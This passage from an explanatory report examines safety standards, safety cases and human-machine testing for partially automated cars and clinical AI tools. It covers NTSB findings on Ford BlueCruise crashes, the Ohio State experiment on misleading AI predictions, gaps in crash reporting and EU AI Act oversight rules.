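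A single limit for each triggering condition can also hide differences between driving situations. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added random noise and other distortions to the camera images of a driving model that turns video into a planned path and an explanation. Averaged over all situations, the model's error stayed within 15% of normal up to a noise level of 50. At stop signals, it stayed within that range up to 70, the highest level tested. But when distortion changed the model's explanation at stop signals, 11.8% of the resulting path errors fell into the two most severe bands, compared with 2.9% in ordinary lane keeping. A developer who set limits based only on when errors begin would therefore allow the most noise at stop signals, where errors are unusually large. The researchers measured deviations from a path rather than crashes, and they note that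 automotive safety standards do not yet cover models of this kind.

Two further documents deal with AI and with the safety case as a whole.

| Standard | Latest edition | What it covers | Example involving a stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | The radar loses power |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Limits of a system that works as designed, and foreseeable misuse | The software discards the radar echo |
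| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Development and monitoring of AI in road vehicles | The training data contain few stopped cars at night |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Criteria for judging an autonomous system's safety case | The case has no evidence about stopped cars |

ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 are being revised. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* lists a new version of ISO 21448 that reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, and UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* discusses a third edition of that standard.

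ISO/PAS 8800 applies only after engineers have analysed the whole vehicle and written its safety requirements. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Really Different with AI?* that the standard requires a traceable link from those requirements to the AI but gives no specific method for making one. They also argue that the industry blames AI for too much. For example, nobody can list every situation a car will meet, whether it runs on AI or hand-written rules. UL 4600 has a similar gap. It helps an assessor judge a finished safety case but does not set out a process for building one, as Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*.

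### From missed frames to crashes

A developer who wants to show that a perception system is safe has to connect its errors to crashes. "The detector finds 95% of vehicles" does not do this, because missing a car parked in a distant driveway is harmless. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, make the connection with a chain of probabilities. For each hazardous situation:

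crash probability ≤ exposure × misperception rate × crash rate

Exposure is how often the situation arises. The misperception rate is how often the system then makes a series of errors that could cause a crash, and the crash rate is how often such a series ends in a crash.

One study examined an automated car approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. The automated car's lidar detector processes ten frames a second, and its tracking software drops an object only after nine missed frames in a row. Using physics and simulation, the study found that in the worst case, the automated car could crash if it stopped braking for 0.48 seconds, or about five frames. The detector would therefore have to miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames of an approach lasting at most 55 frames.

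| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit, allowing for chance | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 490 |

The chance is about 1 in 10,000 per approach when each kind of scene is weighted by how common it is. Crowded scenes account for nearly 90% of this, even though the detector did slightly better in them, because a sample of only 67 frames leaves its performance there very uncertain. Testing on a larger number of crowded scenes might therefore improve the safety case more than a better detector would.

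Salay and colleagues assumed that the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, and arrived at a limit of 2.2 crashes per 10 million frames. At ten frames a second, this would permit a crash about every 5,000 kilometres. Such small per-frame probabilities are hard to interpret without converting them into distance or time. The limit is deliberately pessimistic, since it counts every series of 14 misses as a crash, and the researchers offered it as an illustration of the method.

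The weakest step is the assumption that misses in different frames are independent. As Salay and colleagues acknowledge, a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 1,000 were so unusual that the detector missed it in every frame, that alone would add a risk of 1 in 1,000 per approach, ten times the calculated figure. A driver and the software are also most likely to disagree about these cars, because a driver can recognise an obstacle without having seen one like it before.

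The calculation also needs a correct answer for every frame, and people usually supply it by labelling images. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, trace uncertainty in perception to seven sources:

- the definition of the thing to detect
- the range of situations in the training and test data
- how visible the thing is
- the sensors
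- the labels
- what the model has learned
- differences between development and real driving

Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person in the road who is neither riding nor inside a vehicle. Someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian by this definition, but labellers who don't have it might choose "cyclist". A network that outputs "pedestrian" would then be marked wrong even though its output fits the definition. Czarnecki and Salay suggest measuring how often labellers disagree, which would at least show developers which labels are in doubt.

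### Safety cases at York and in English hospitals

Researchers at the University of York have developed two widely cited methods for building safety cases (described in Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025, *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*). AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) covers a single machine-learning component, while SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole autonomous system and its surroundings. In an example that Salay and colleagues cite, a requirement that a car stop for people at a crossing might lead to a requirement that its detector locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres. Developers using AMLAS would argue that the data, training and tests give good reason to expect the detector to be that accurate. SACE would cover whether stopping is the right response and what happens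 when the car leaves the conditions it was built for.

Preston and colleagues, who work at York, criticise how engineers apply such methods. They reviewed 22 projects that York's assurance programme had supported and found that only one had used a method to study the wider work system, meaning the people, tasks, equipment and organisation around the technology. Researchers on that project, which concerned AI for emergency calls to the Welsh Ambulance Service, observed and interviewed staff before making recommendations. Some of the other projects, such as one on detecting wildfires from satellites, had less need to do this. But a project on predicting how drivers take over from automation called its framework "human-centred", and Preston and colleagues did not think it met their definition.

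The English health service requires safety cases for health software under two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that use the software, such as hospitals. Each manufacturer and organisation must have a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case report. In principle, this split suits disagreements between software and clinicians, because the manufacturer knows how often its program misses a tumour and the hospital knows whether its radiologists have time to look for tumours themselves.

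The strength of a safety argument depends largely on what the hazard log counts as a safeguard. An entry for an X-ray program might give the hazard as "program does not mark a tumour" and the safeguard as "radiologist reads every image". This safeguard is strong if the radiologist reads the image before seeing the program's output, and weaker if the unmarked image is already on the screen. The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* similarly assumes that a person will catch the machine's error. In its example, an automated insulin pump fails to recognise that a patient with sepsis needs tighter control of blood sugar. The pump explains its decisions, and a clinician with suitable training spots the discrepancy. Experiments on explanations and training give much less reason to be confident that the clinician would spot it.

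Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases assume a fixed design and a known correct answer. A hospital that uses an AI chatbot may have neither, because the developer can update the model without notice and doctors may disagree about the diagnosis. Lee and colleagues propose updating the case continually with new test results and comparing the system with existing practice when there is no agreed correct answer. This comparison sets a low standard where existing practice is poor, as it is for sepsis, where it includes a great many false alerts.

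Another problem is that the people who write a safety case usually want to release the product. Loba and colleagues recommend a separate argument about how far to trust the main one, with independent reviewers who look for "defeaters", or specific reasons a claim might be false. A good reviewer could find a defeater for the claim "the driver will brake if the car does not" within a few minutes.

### What each method assumes about the person

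All of these methods can expose some disagreements, but each relies on an assumption about the driver or clinician at some point.

| Method | Disagreements it can catch | What it assumes about people |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | All five forms, if analysts include the person's picture of the automation | How often and how fast they respond |
| Larwood and colleagues' decision loops | False reports, conflicting labels or predictions, and doubts about whether the system can cope; omissions only if silence counts as a message | How they react to poor output |
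| ISO 26262 | Any form, but only when a fault causes it | How well drivers can control the car after a fault |
| ISO 21448 | Omissions, false reports, wrong labels and wrong predictions; disputes about capability when they lead to misuse | Which misuse is foreseeable, and how well users understand the system's limits |
| ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS | Errors by an AI component, including omissions, false reports and wrong labels | Whatever the system-level requirements assume |
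| Salay and colleagues' perception case | Omissions, false reports and wrong labels that could cause a crash | That labellers are right |
| SACE | The AI component's errors, wrong predictions, and use outside the intended conditions | How people around the system behave |
| UL 4600 | Any form, if the assessor finds it missing from the safety case | Whatever the case assumes, unless the assessor objects |
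| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Any form that someone enters in the hazard log | That clinicians notice errors and correct them |

For a Level 2 car, Salay and colleagues' formula would need one more factor, the chance that the driver fails to brake when the detector misses a stopped car. Engineers cannot estimate this chance from studies of ordinary driving, because drivers watch the road less when the automation is on.

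Telling people to pay attention may not be enough to prevent errors caused by automation. *Considering human/machine interactions* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf) cites a case study in health computing in which users made such errors even when they stayed vigilant, followed the instructions and said they did not trust the system.

An assumption that is true at first can also become false as a system improves. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how this happens with safety drivers, who supervise test vehicles and report the errors they notice for engineers to fix. Suppose a car makes 100 kinds of error and its drivers reliably catch 90 of them. Once engineers have fixed those 90, the car is much safer, but the remaining 10 are all ones that drivers tend to miss. A safety case that still assumes that drivers catch 90% of errors would then be badly wrong.

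## Testing people and machines together, and monitoring them in use

Safety arguments for shared tasks need an estimate of how often the person will catch the machine's errors. Developers cannot get that estimate by testing the person and the machine separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinician working alone is right on 850 of 1,000 cases and a program is right on 900. Both are right on 780 cases, only the program on 120, only the clinician on 70, and neither on 30. If the clinician keeps every judgement that the program agrees with, then:

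correct final decisions = 780 + 120 × adoption rate + 70 × resistance rate

With the dermatologists' rates from Küper and colleagues' experiment (10% and 86%), the pair gets 852 cases right, barely more than the clinician alone. With the rates of the physicians who used CORA (64% and 65%), it gets 902 right, about the same as the program alone. Other rates could produce any total from 780 to 970.

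The formula also assumes that the clinician's first judgement doesn't depend on whether the program is there. Drivers break the equivalent assumption when they look away from the road because the car is steering. A developer therefore has to test people while they use the machine.

### The Ohio State experiment

In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) ran such a test with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant assessed ten past intensive-care patients in a simulated remote-monitoring task and rated their concern about each on a ten-point scale. A good assessor would give high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

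Every case came with a display of vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, participants had no AI help, an AI prediction of the chance of an emergency, AI annotations marking the relevant data, or both the prediction and the annotations. The predictions ranged from accurate to badly misleading, depending on the patient.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an article by the three researchers, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages describe how well participants separated emergencies from other patients. Suppose that without AI, participants rated their concern for emergencies four points higher, on average, than for other patients. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to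 6.4 points, a 100% decline would close it, and a 120% decline would reverse it, leaving concern for emergencies 0.8 points lower than for other patients.

The algorithm did badly on some patients whom nurses assessed easily without it. Testing the nurses and the algorithm separately would have suggested that they would work well together, because the nurses were strong where the algorithm was weak. But participants who saw the misleading predictions no longer assessed these patients well. The annotations did not prevent this, even when the marked data contradicted the prediction. Rayo says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction, displayed as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the annotations had.

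An average would hide this collapse. Suppose each of a tool's predictions either improves performance by 60% or reduces it by 108% (the midpoints of the ranges for the best and worst kinds of prediction). If one prediction in 20 reduces performance, the average improvement is still about 52%. The average turns negative only when more than about 36% of predictions reduce performance.

The experiment had many participants but few patients, so the results for the most misleading predictions rest on very few cases. Most participants were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show how experienced staff would do. Participants gave ratings instead of treating anyone, and could not examine the patient or ask a colleague. The experiment is good evidence that a wrong prediction can override sound judgement, but it does not show how often this happens on a ward.

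### Joint activity testing

The three researchers call their method joint activity testing. A team gives people realistic cases that range from easy to very hard, including cases where the machine performs well, performs poorly or fails. The team reports the results separately for each level of machine performance, so a buyer can see how much the tool helps when it is right and how much damage it does when it is wrong.

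The researchers warn against simply fixing each failure that a test exposes, because no test covers every situation and a fix can introduce new faults. They want developers to help users recognise and recover from errors that nobody predicted. One of their design principles is that a machine should convey how its picture of the world differs from reality, even when it has not detected the difference. Showing users the underlying data is one way to try to meet this demanding standard, but the Ohio State participants had those data and still followed the prediction.

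The method is slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored cases, and needs specialists to design the scenarios and analyse the results. Most of the group's earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants. The researchers are writing software and a guide to simplify the work, so that developers can run tests while a design is still easy to change.

### Road tests of automatic braking

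Official and consumer car tests mostly examine the equipment alone. The 2022 Mustang Mach-E did well in the automatic braking tests of its time, but the NTSB notes that the test speeds were far below the 72 and 75 mph at which the two BlueCruise cars crashed.

| Test with a stationary car ahead | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| US government rating programme, automatic braking | 25 mph |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), until 2025 | 25 mph |
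| IIHS, from April 2025 | 43 mph |
| Euro NCAP, automatic braking | 50 mph |
| New US standard: must avoid the collision | 62 mph |
| New US standard: must brake, by an unspecified amount | 90 mph |
| Euro NCAP, adaptive cruise control | 81 mph |

The cruise control test would expose a design like Ford's, which does not slow for stationary cars when the vehicle is travelling above 65 mph. No American rating programme has an equivalent test.

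The new US standard, FMVSS 127, will require automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks, and will require cars to avoid hitting pedestrians at up to 45 mph, including in darkness. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, the standard would only require a car to start braking before impact. The NTSB calculated that if a car travelling at 74 mph began braking 146 feet from an obstacle, the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. The risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76% to less than 1%. But the standard does not require braking to begin that early at 74 mph.

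The standard limits false alarms with two track tests. The car drives at 50 mph, over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks in one test and between two parked cars in the other. The system may not add more than 0.25 g of braking in either test. Both are sensible choices, because metal in the road and objects beside the lane produce confusing radar echoes. However, they provide little evidence about phantom braking at 75 mph or in response to shadows and overhead signs, and two staged scenes cannot measure false alarms per mile.

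NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) gives manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026 the agency moved to postpone the main deadline to September 2031, announcing this in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, as saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a safety group, objected the same day in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). It called the delay unnecessary and hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up driverless cars,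 which also depend on automatic braking. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a briefing by the law firm Nelson Mullins, notes that the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts the change, and that a court challenge to the standard is on hold.

### Tests of driver monitoring

The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. Euro NCAP sets stricter requirements for its top ratings. The system must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within any 30-second period, and it must detect a phone held at several positions around the steering wheel, including just below the view through the windscreen. IIHS tests whether the system can track the driver's eyes and head and detect an object in the driver's hand. IIHS also checks whether drivers can fool the system, for example by hanging a weight on the wheel to imitate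 a hand.

Ford's system let drivers look away for five seconds before alerting them. Under the three-second rule, the San Antonio driver's last alert would have come at least two seconds earlier, or about ten seconds before impact, which might have given the driver enough time to avoid the crash.

The ten-second rule might have helped less. The driver had looked away for at least five seconds before that alert, and he looked at the screen for four of the last five seconds before the crash, for a total of at least nine seconds. If he had looked away for eight seconds before the alert, which is also consistent with the data, the total would have reached ten about 2.6 seconds before impact, too late for him to stop. Earlier glances could have triggered the warning sooner, but the camera's record doesn't go back far enough to show them.

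The IIHS ratings of partial automation assess how the equipment responds to distraction, not whether a driver who gets a warning then notices a stopped car. Consumer Reports rates some of the same cars differently, although both organisations rated BlueCruise favourably.

Crash rates measure the driver and the car together. An IIHS study cited by the NTSB (Cicchino, 2024) found that, among Nissan and BMW models from 2013 to 2019, cars with Level 2 systems did not crash less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking. These systems are now old, but the result is a reason to ask manufacturers for evidence of benefit before they describe partial automation as a safety feature.

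### What the NTSB requested in 2026

The NTSB can investigate crashes and recommend changes, but it cannot require those changes. In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) made six recommendations and asked for replies within 90 days.

| Recipient | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Publish guidelines for partial automation, including top speeds that match what the whole system can handle |
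| NHTSA | Require cars with Level 2 systems to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes |
| NHTSA | Require those cars to record the automation's status, its alerts and its faults |
| NHTSA | Require driver monitoring that counts repeated short glances and can tell a look at the road from a look at a phone |
| Ford | Make the same improvements to its driver monitoring |
| Ford | Keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit speeding |

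Shepardson reported for Reuters on 31 March that NHTSA would review the recommendations and had three pending investigations of BlueCruise. Ford promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration" and pointed out that alcohol had impaired one of the drivers. In a longer statement in CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*, Ford added that the investigation had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which concerned a system that worked as Ford had designed it. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said both crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version.

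The recording recommendation's minimum list includes whether the automation was available and active, but not which objects the car had detected. If NHTSA adopted only that minimum, investigators of a crash like the one in San Antonio would learn that BlueCruise was on, but might not be able to tell whether the car had missed the other vehicle or had detected it with too little confidence to brake.

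### Testing a clinical system before it affects patients

Medical device makers often have to show that people can use a product safely. In a usability validation, representative users carry out critical tasks in a realistic setting while observers record errors and near misses. FDA's guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Fifteen is enough to find common problems, but if one user in ten would make a particular dangerous error, there is a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) that none of the 15 will make it. Observers also cannot tell whether users would notice the software failing if it always works during the session.

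FDA also asks manufacturers of software that marks possible disease on images to compare clinicians' performance with and without it. This tests clinician and software together, but the results are usually averages over many readers and cases, which can hide a collapse like the one in the Ohio State experiment.

Hospitals can do further checks before buying a tool. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* describes options ranging from vendor demonstrations to the hospital's own clinical scenarios, usability tests and trial installations. It warns that without local testing, a hospital may introduce new risks because the tool does not fit its patients or other systems.

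In a silent trial, the system runs on current patients and stores its output, but clinicians do not see it. The hospital can count how many alerts staff would have received on each shift, how many would have been correct, and how often the system and the clinicians made the same mistake. It can also measure how clinicians perform without the system, which may be its last chance to do so. Dutta and colleagues evaluated the revised Epic sepsis model in a silent trial, so the alerts could not distort the labels used to judge them.

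A silent trial, however, cannot show how clinicians would respond to the output. The hospital also has to decide beforehand what to do if a reviewer finds an alert for an untreated patient in danger. Telling the clinicians would spoil a small part of the data, but the patient could die if nobody tells them.

Car developers use a similar method, often called shadow mode, in which the software plans manoeuvres while a person drives, and engineers compare its plans with what the driver did. This can expose an obstacle the software missed, because the driver brakes where the software would not have. But the driver is fully in control, so shadow mode doesn't measure how quickly they would react after half an hour of automated steering.

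Testers usually have to plant errors to find out how people respond to them. Estimating a resistance rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 decisions in which the clinician was right at first and the advice was wrong. The pathology model that was wrong in 2.3% of readings would need at least 4,300 readings to produce that many. With errors planted in 20% of cases, about 500 readings would be enough. But people may be more watchful when errors are this frequent, so the test can overstate how well they resist wrong advice. Airport security services reduce this problem by occasionally inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags during normal shifts, then immediately telling the screener that the image was planted. A hospital could do the same with archived scans, provided that no planted result could enter a real patient's record.

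Under current reporting guidelines, trial reports should include some of this information. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care*, DECIDE-AI, which covers early clinical studies, emphasises human factors and signs of danger. SPIRIT-AI, for trial plans, and CONSORT-AI, for trial results, emphasise the software version, how people interacted with it, and changes in the data it receives. These guidelines make published trials easier to judge but do not require anyone to run a trial.

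### Checking more than the conflicts

Once a decision support system is in use, a hospital that wants to learn from disagreements between clinicians and the system needs to record the clinician's first judgement, the system's output and version, whether the clinician saw that output, the final decision and the patient's outcome. Most records contain only some of these.

It is tempting to save effort by investigating only the cases in which the two readings conflict. This makes both readers appear better than they are, because it counts every shared error as a success. In the earlier screening example, 200,000 people attend and 2,000 have the disease. The machine detects 90% of them and the human reader 80%. If the programme establishes the truth only for conflicts and assumes that both readers are right whenever they agree, it will calculate these sensitivities:

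| | True sensitivity | Apparent, if both miss 40 cases | Apparent, if both miss 120 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| Human reader | 80% | 84% | 87% |

The more misses a screening programme's readers and machine share, the better both appear. If the machine were replaced with one trained to imitate the readers, the programme's measured performance could therefore rise even as it found fewer cancers.

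One correction is to audit a random sample of agreed cases, but for a rare disease the sample has to be very large. In the example with 40 shared misses, only about one in 4,600 of the people both readers clear has the disease, so an audit of 1,000 would probably find no cases. Linking the screening records to a cancer registry works better, although the results take years to arrive.

A car's later sensor data can reveal some of its perception errors within seconds. If a car detects a stationary vehicle at 20 metres, its developer can check the recording to see whether the software should have detected it at 80. This works only for objects that the software eventually detects. Developers can find more errors by also reviewing every time the driver braked, but they will still miss hazards that neither the driver nor the software noticed and that caused no crash.

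### Why crash reports are incomplete

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. These include crashes that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or led to a vehicle being towed. The rule applies only to crashes the manufacturer knows about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB contacted the company.

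By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while Ford had reported 35 and nine other manufacturers had reported fewer than ten each. A manufacturer that collects less information appears safer, so the 70-fold difference between Tesla and Ford doesn't measure the relative danger of their systems. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, and that data was the source of 83% of its reports. Automatically sent data was the source of at most two of Ford's reports, because the data Ford's cars transmitted did not include whether an airbag had gone off. The NTSB concluded that the database probably doesn't reflect the full extent of Level 2 crashes or their causes.

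Even a complete count of crashes would not give a crash rate, because manufacturers do not have to report how many miles people drive with the systems on. The NTSB asked for that figure in 2017. It closed the request in 2026, marking the response unacceptable, and replaced it with recommendations that do not mention mileage. NHTSA had also planned to consider requiring cars to record data on partial automation, but dropped the plan in 2025. A separate change to US crash recorders extends the recording from five seconds to 20, which would show more of a car's speed and braking before a crash but add no data about its automation.

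Companies can also withhold parts of their reports from the public. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* lists three fields that companies may claim as confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the description of what happened. The description is the most likely to reveal a disagreement, since it might include the fact that the driver saw the obstacle and expected the car to brake.

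Reports on medical devices have similar gaps, as the incidents collected by Reuters and by Babic and colleagues illustrate. These reports depend even more on someone noticing a problem. If a doctor and a program both miss a tumour, nobody may notice for months.

### What the law requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

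The Act covers most AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. It largely leaves cars to separate vehicle legislation, in which the European Commission must take these requirements into account. As adopted in 2024, the Act set start dates of 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

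The US exemption for decision support that professionals can independently review depends on a similar idea. FDA's 2026 guidance on the exemption is more lenient than the 2022 version. The agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software merely because it gives a single recommendation, when only one option is clinically appropriate. Because FDA does not review exempt software, it does not check before sale whether busy clinicians examine the basis for the advice. The tool in the Ohio State experiment would probably not be exempt, because it warned of imminent emergencies and FDA does not exempt software for urgent decisions.

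Morey, Rayo and Woods argue in AI Frontiers that Article 14 and similar frameworks call for human oversight without examining how AI changes the overseers' judgement. The experimental evidence supports their argument. Participants in their study had the patient's data and were free to disregard the prediction, and the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training in evaluating AI output. Both groups followed bad advice, even though they would meet much of Article 14's description of an overseer.

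The law covers everything from recruitment software to heart monitors, so it can hardly specify a test for each, but technical standards could add the detail later. They could require manufacturers to publish how often representative users reject the system's wrong outputs and accept its correct ones. For many diagnostic tools, a study with about 500 readings and planted errors would be enough for a rough first estimate of these rates.
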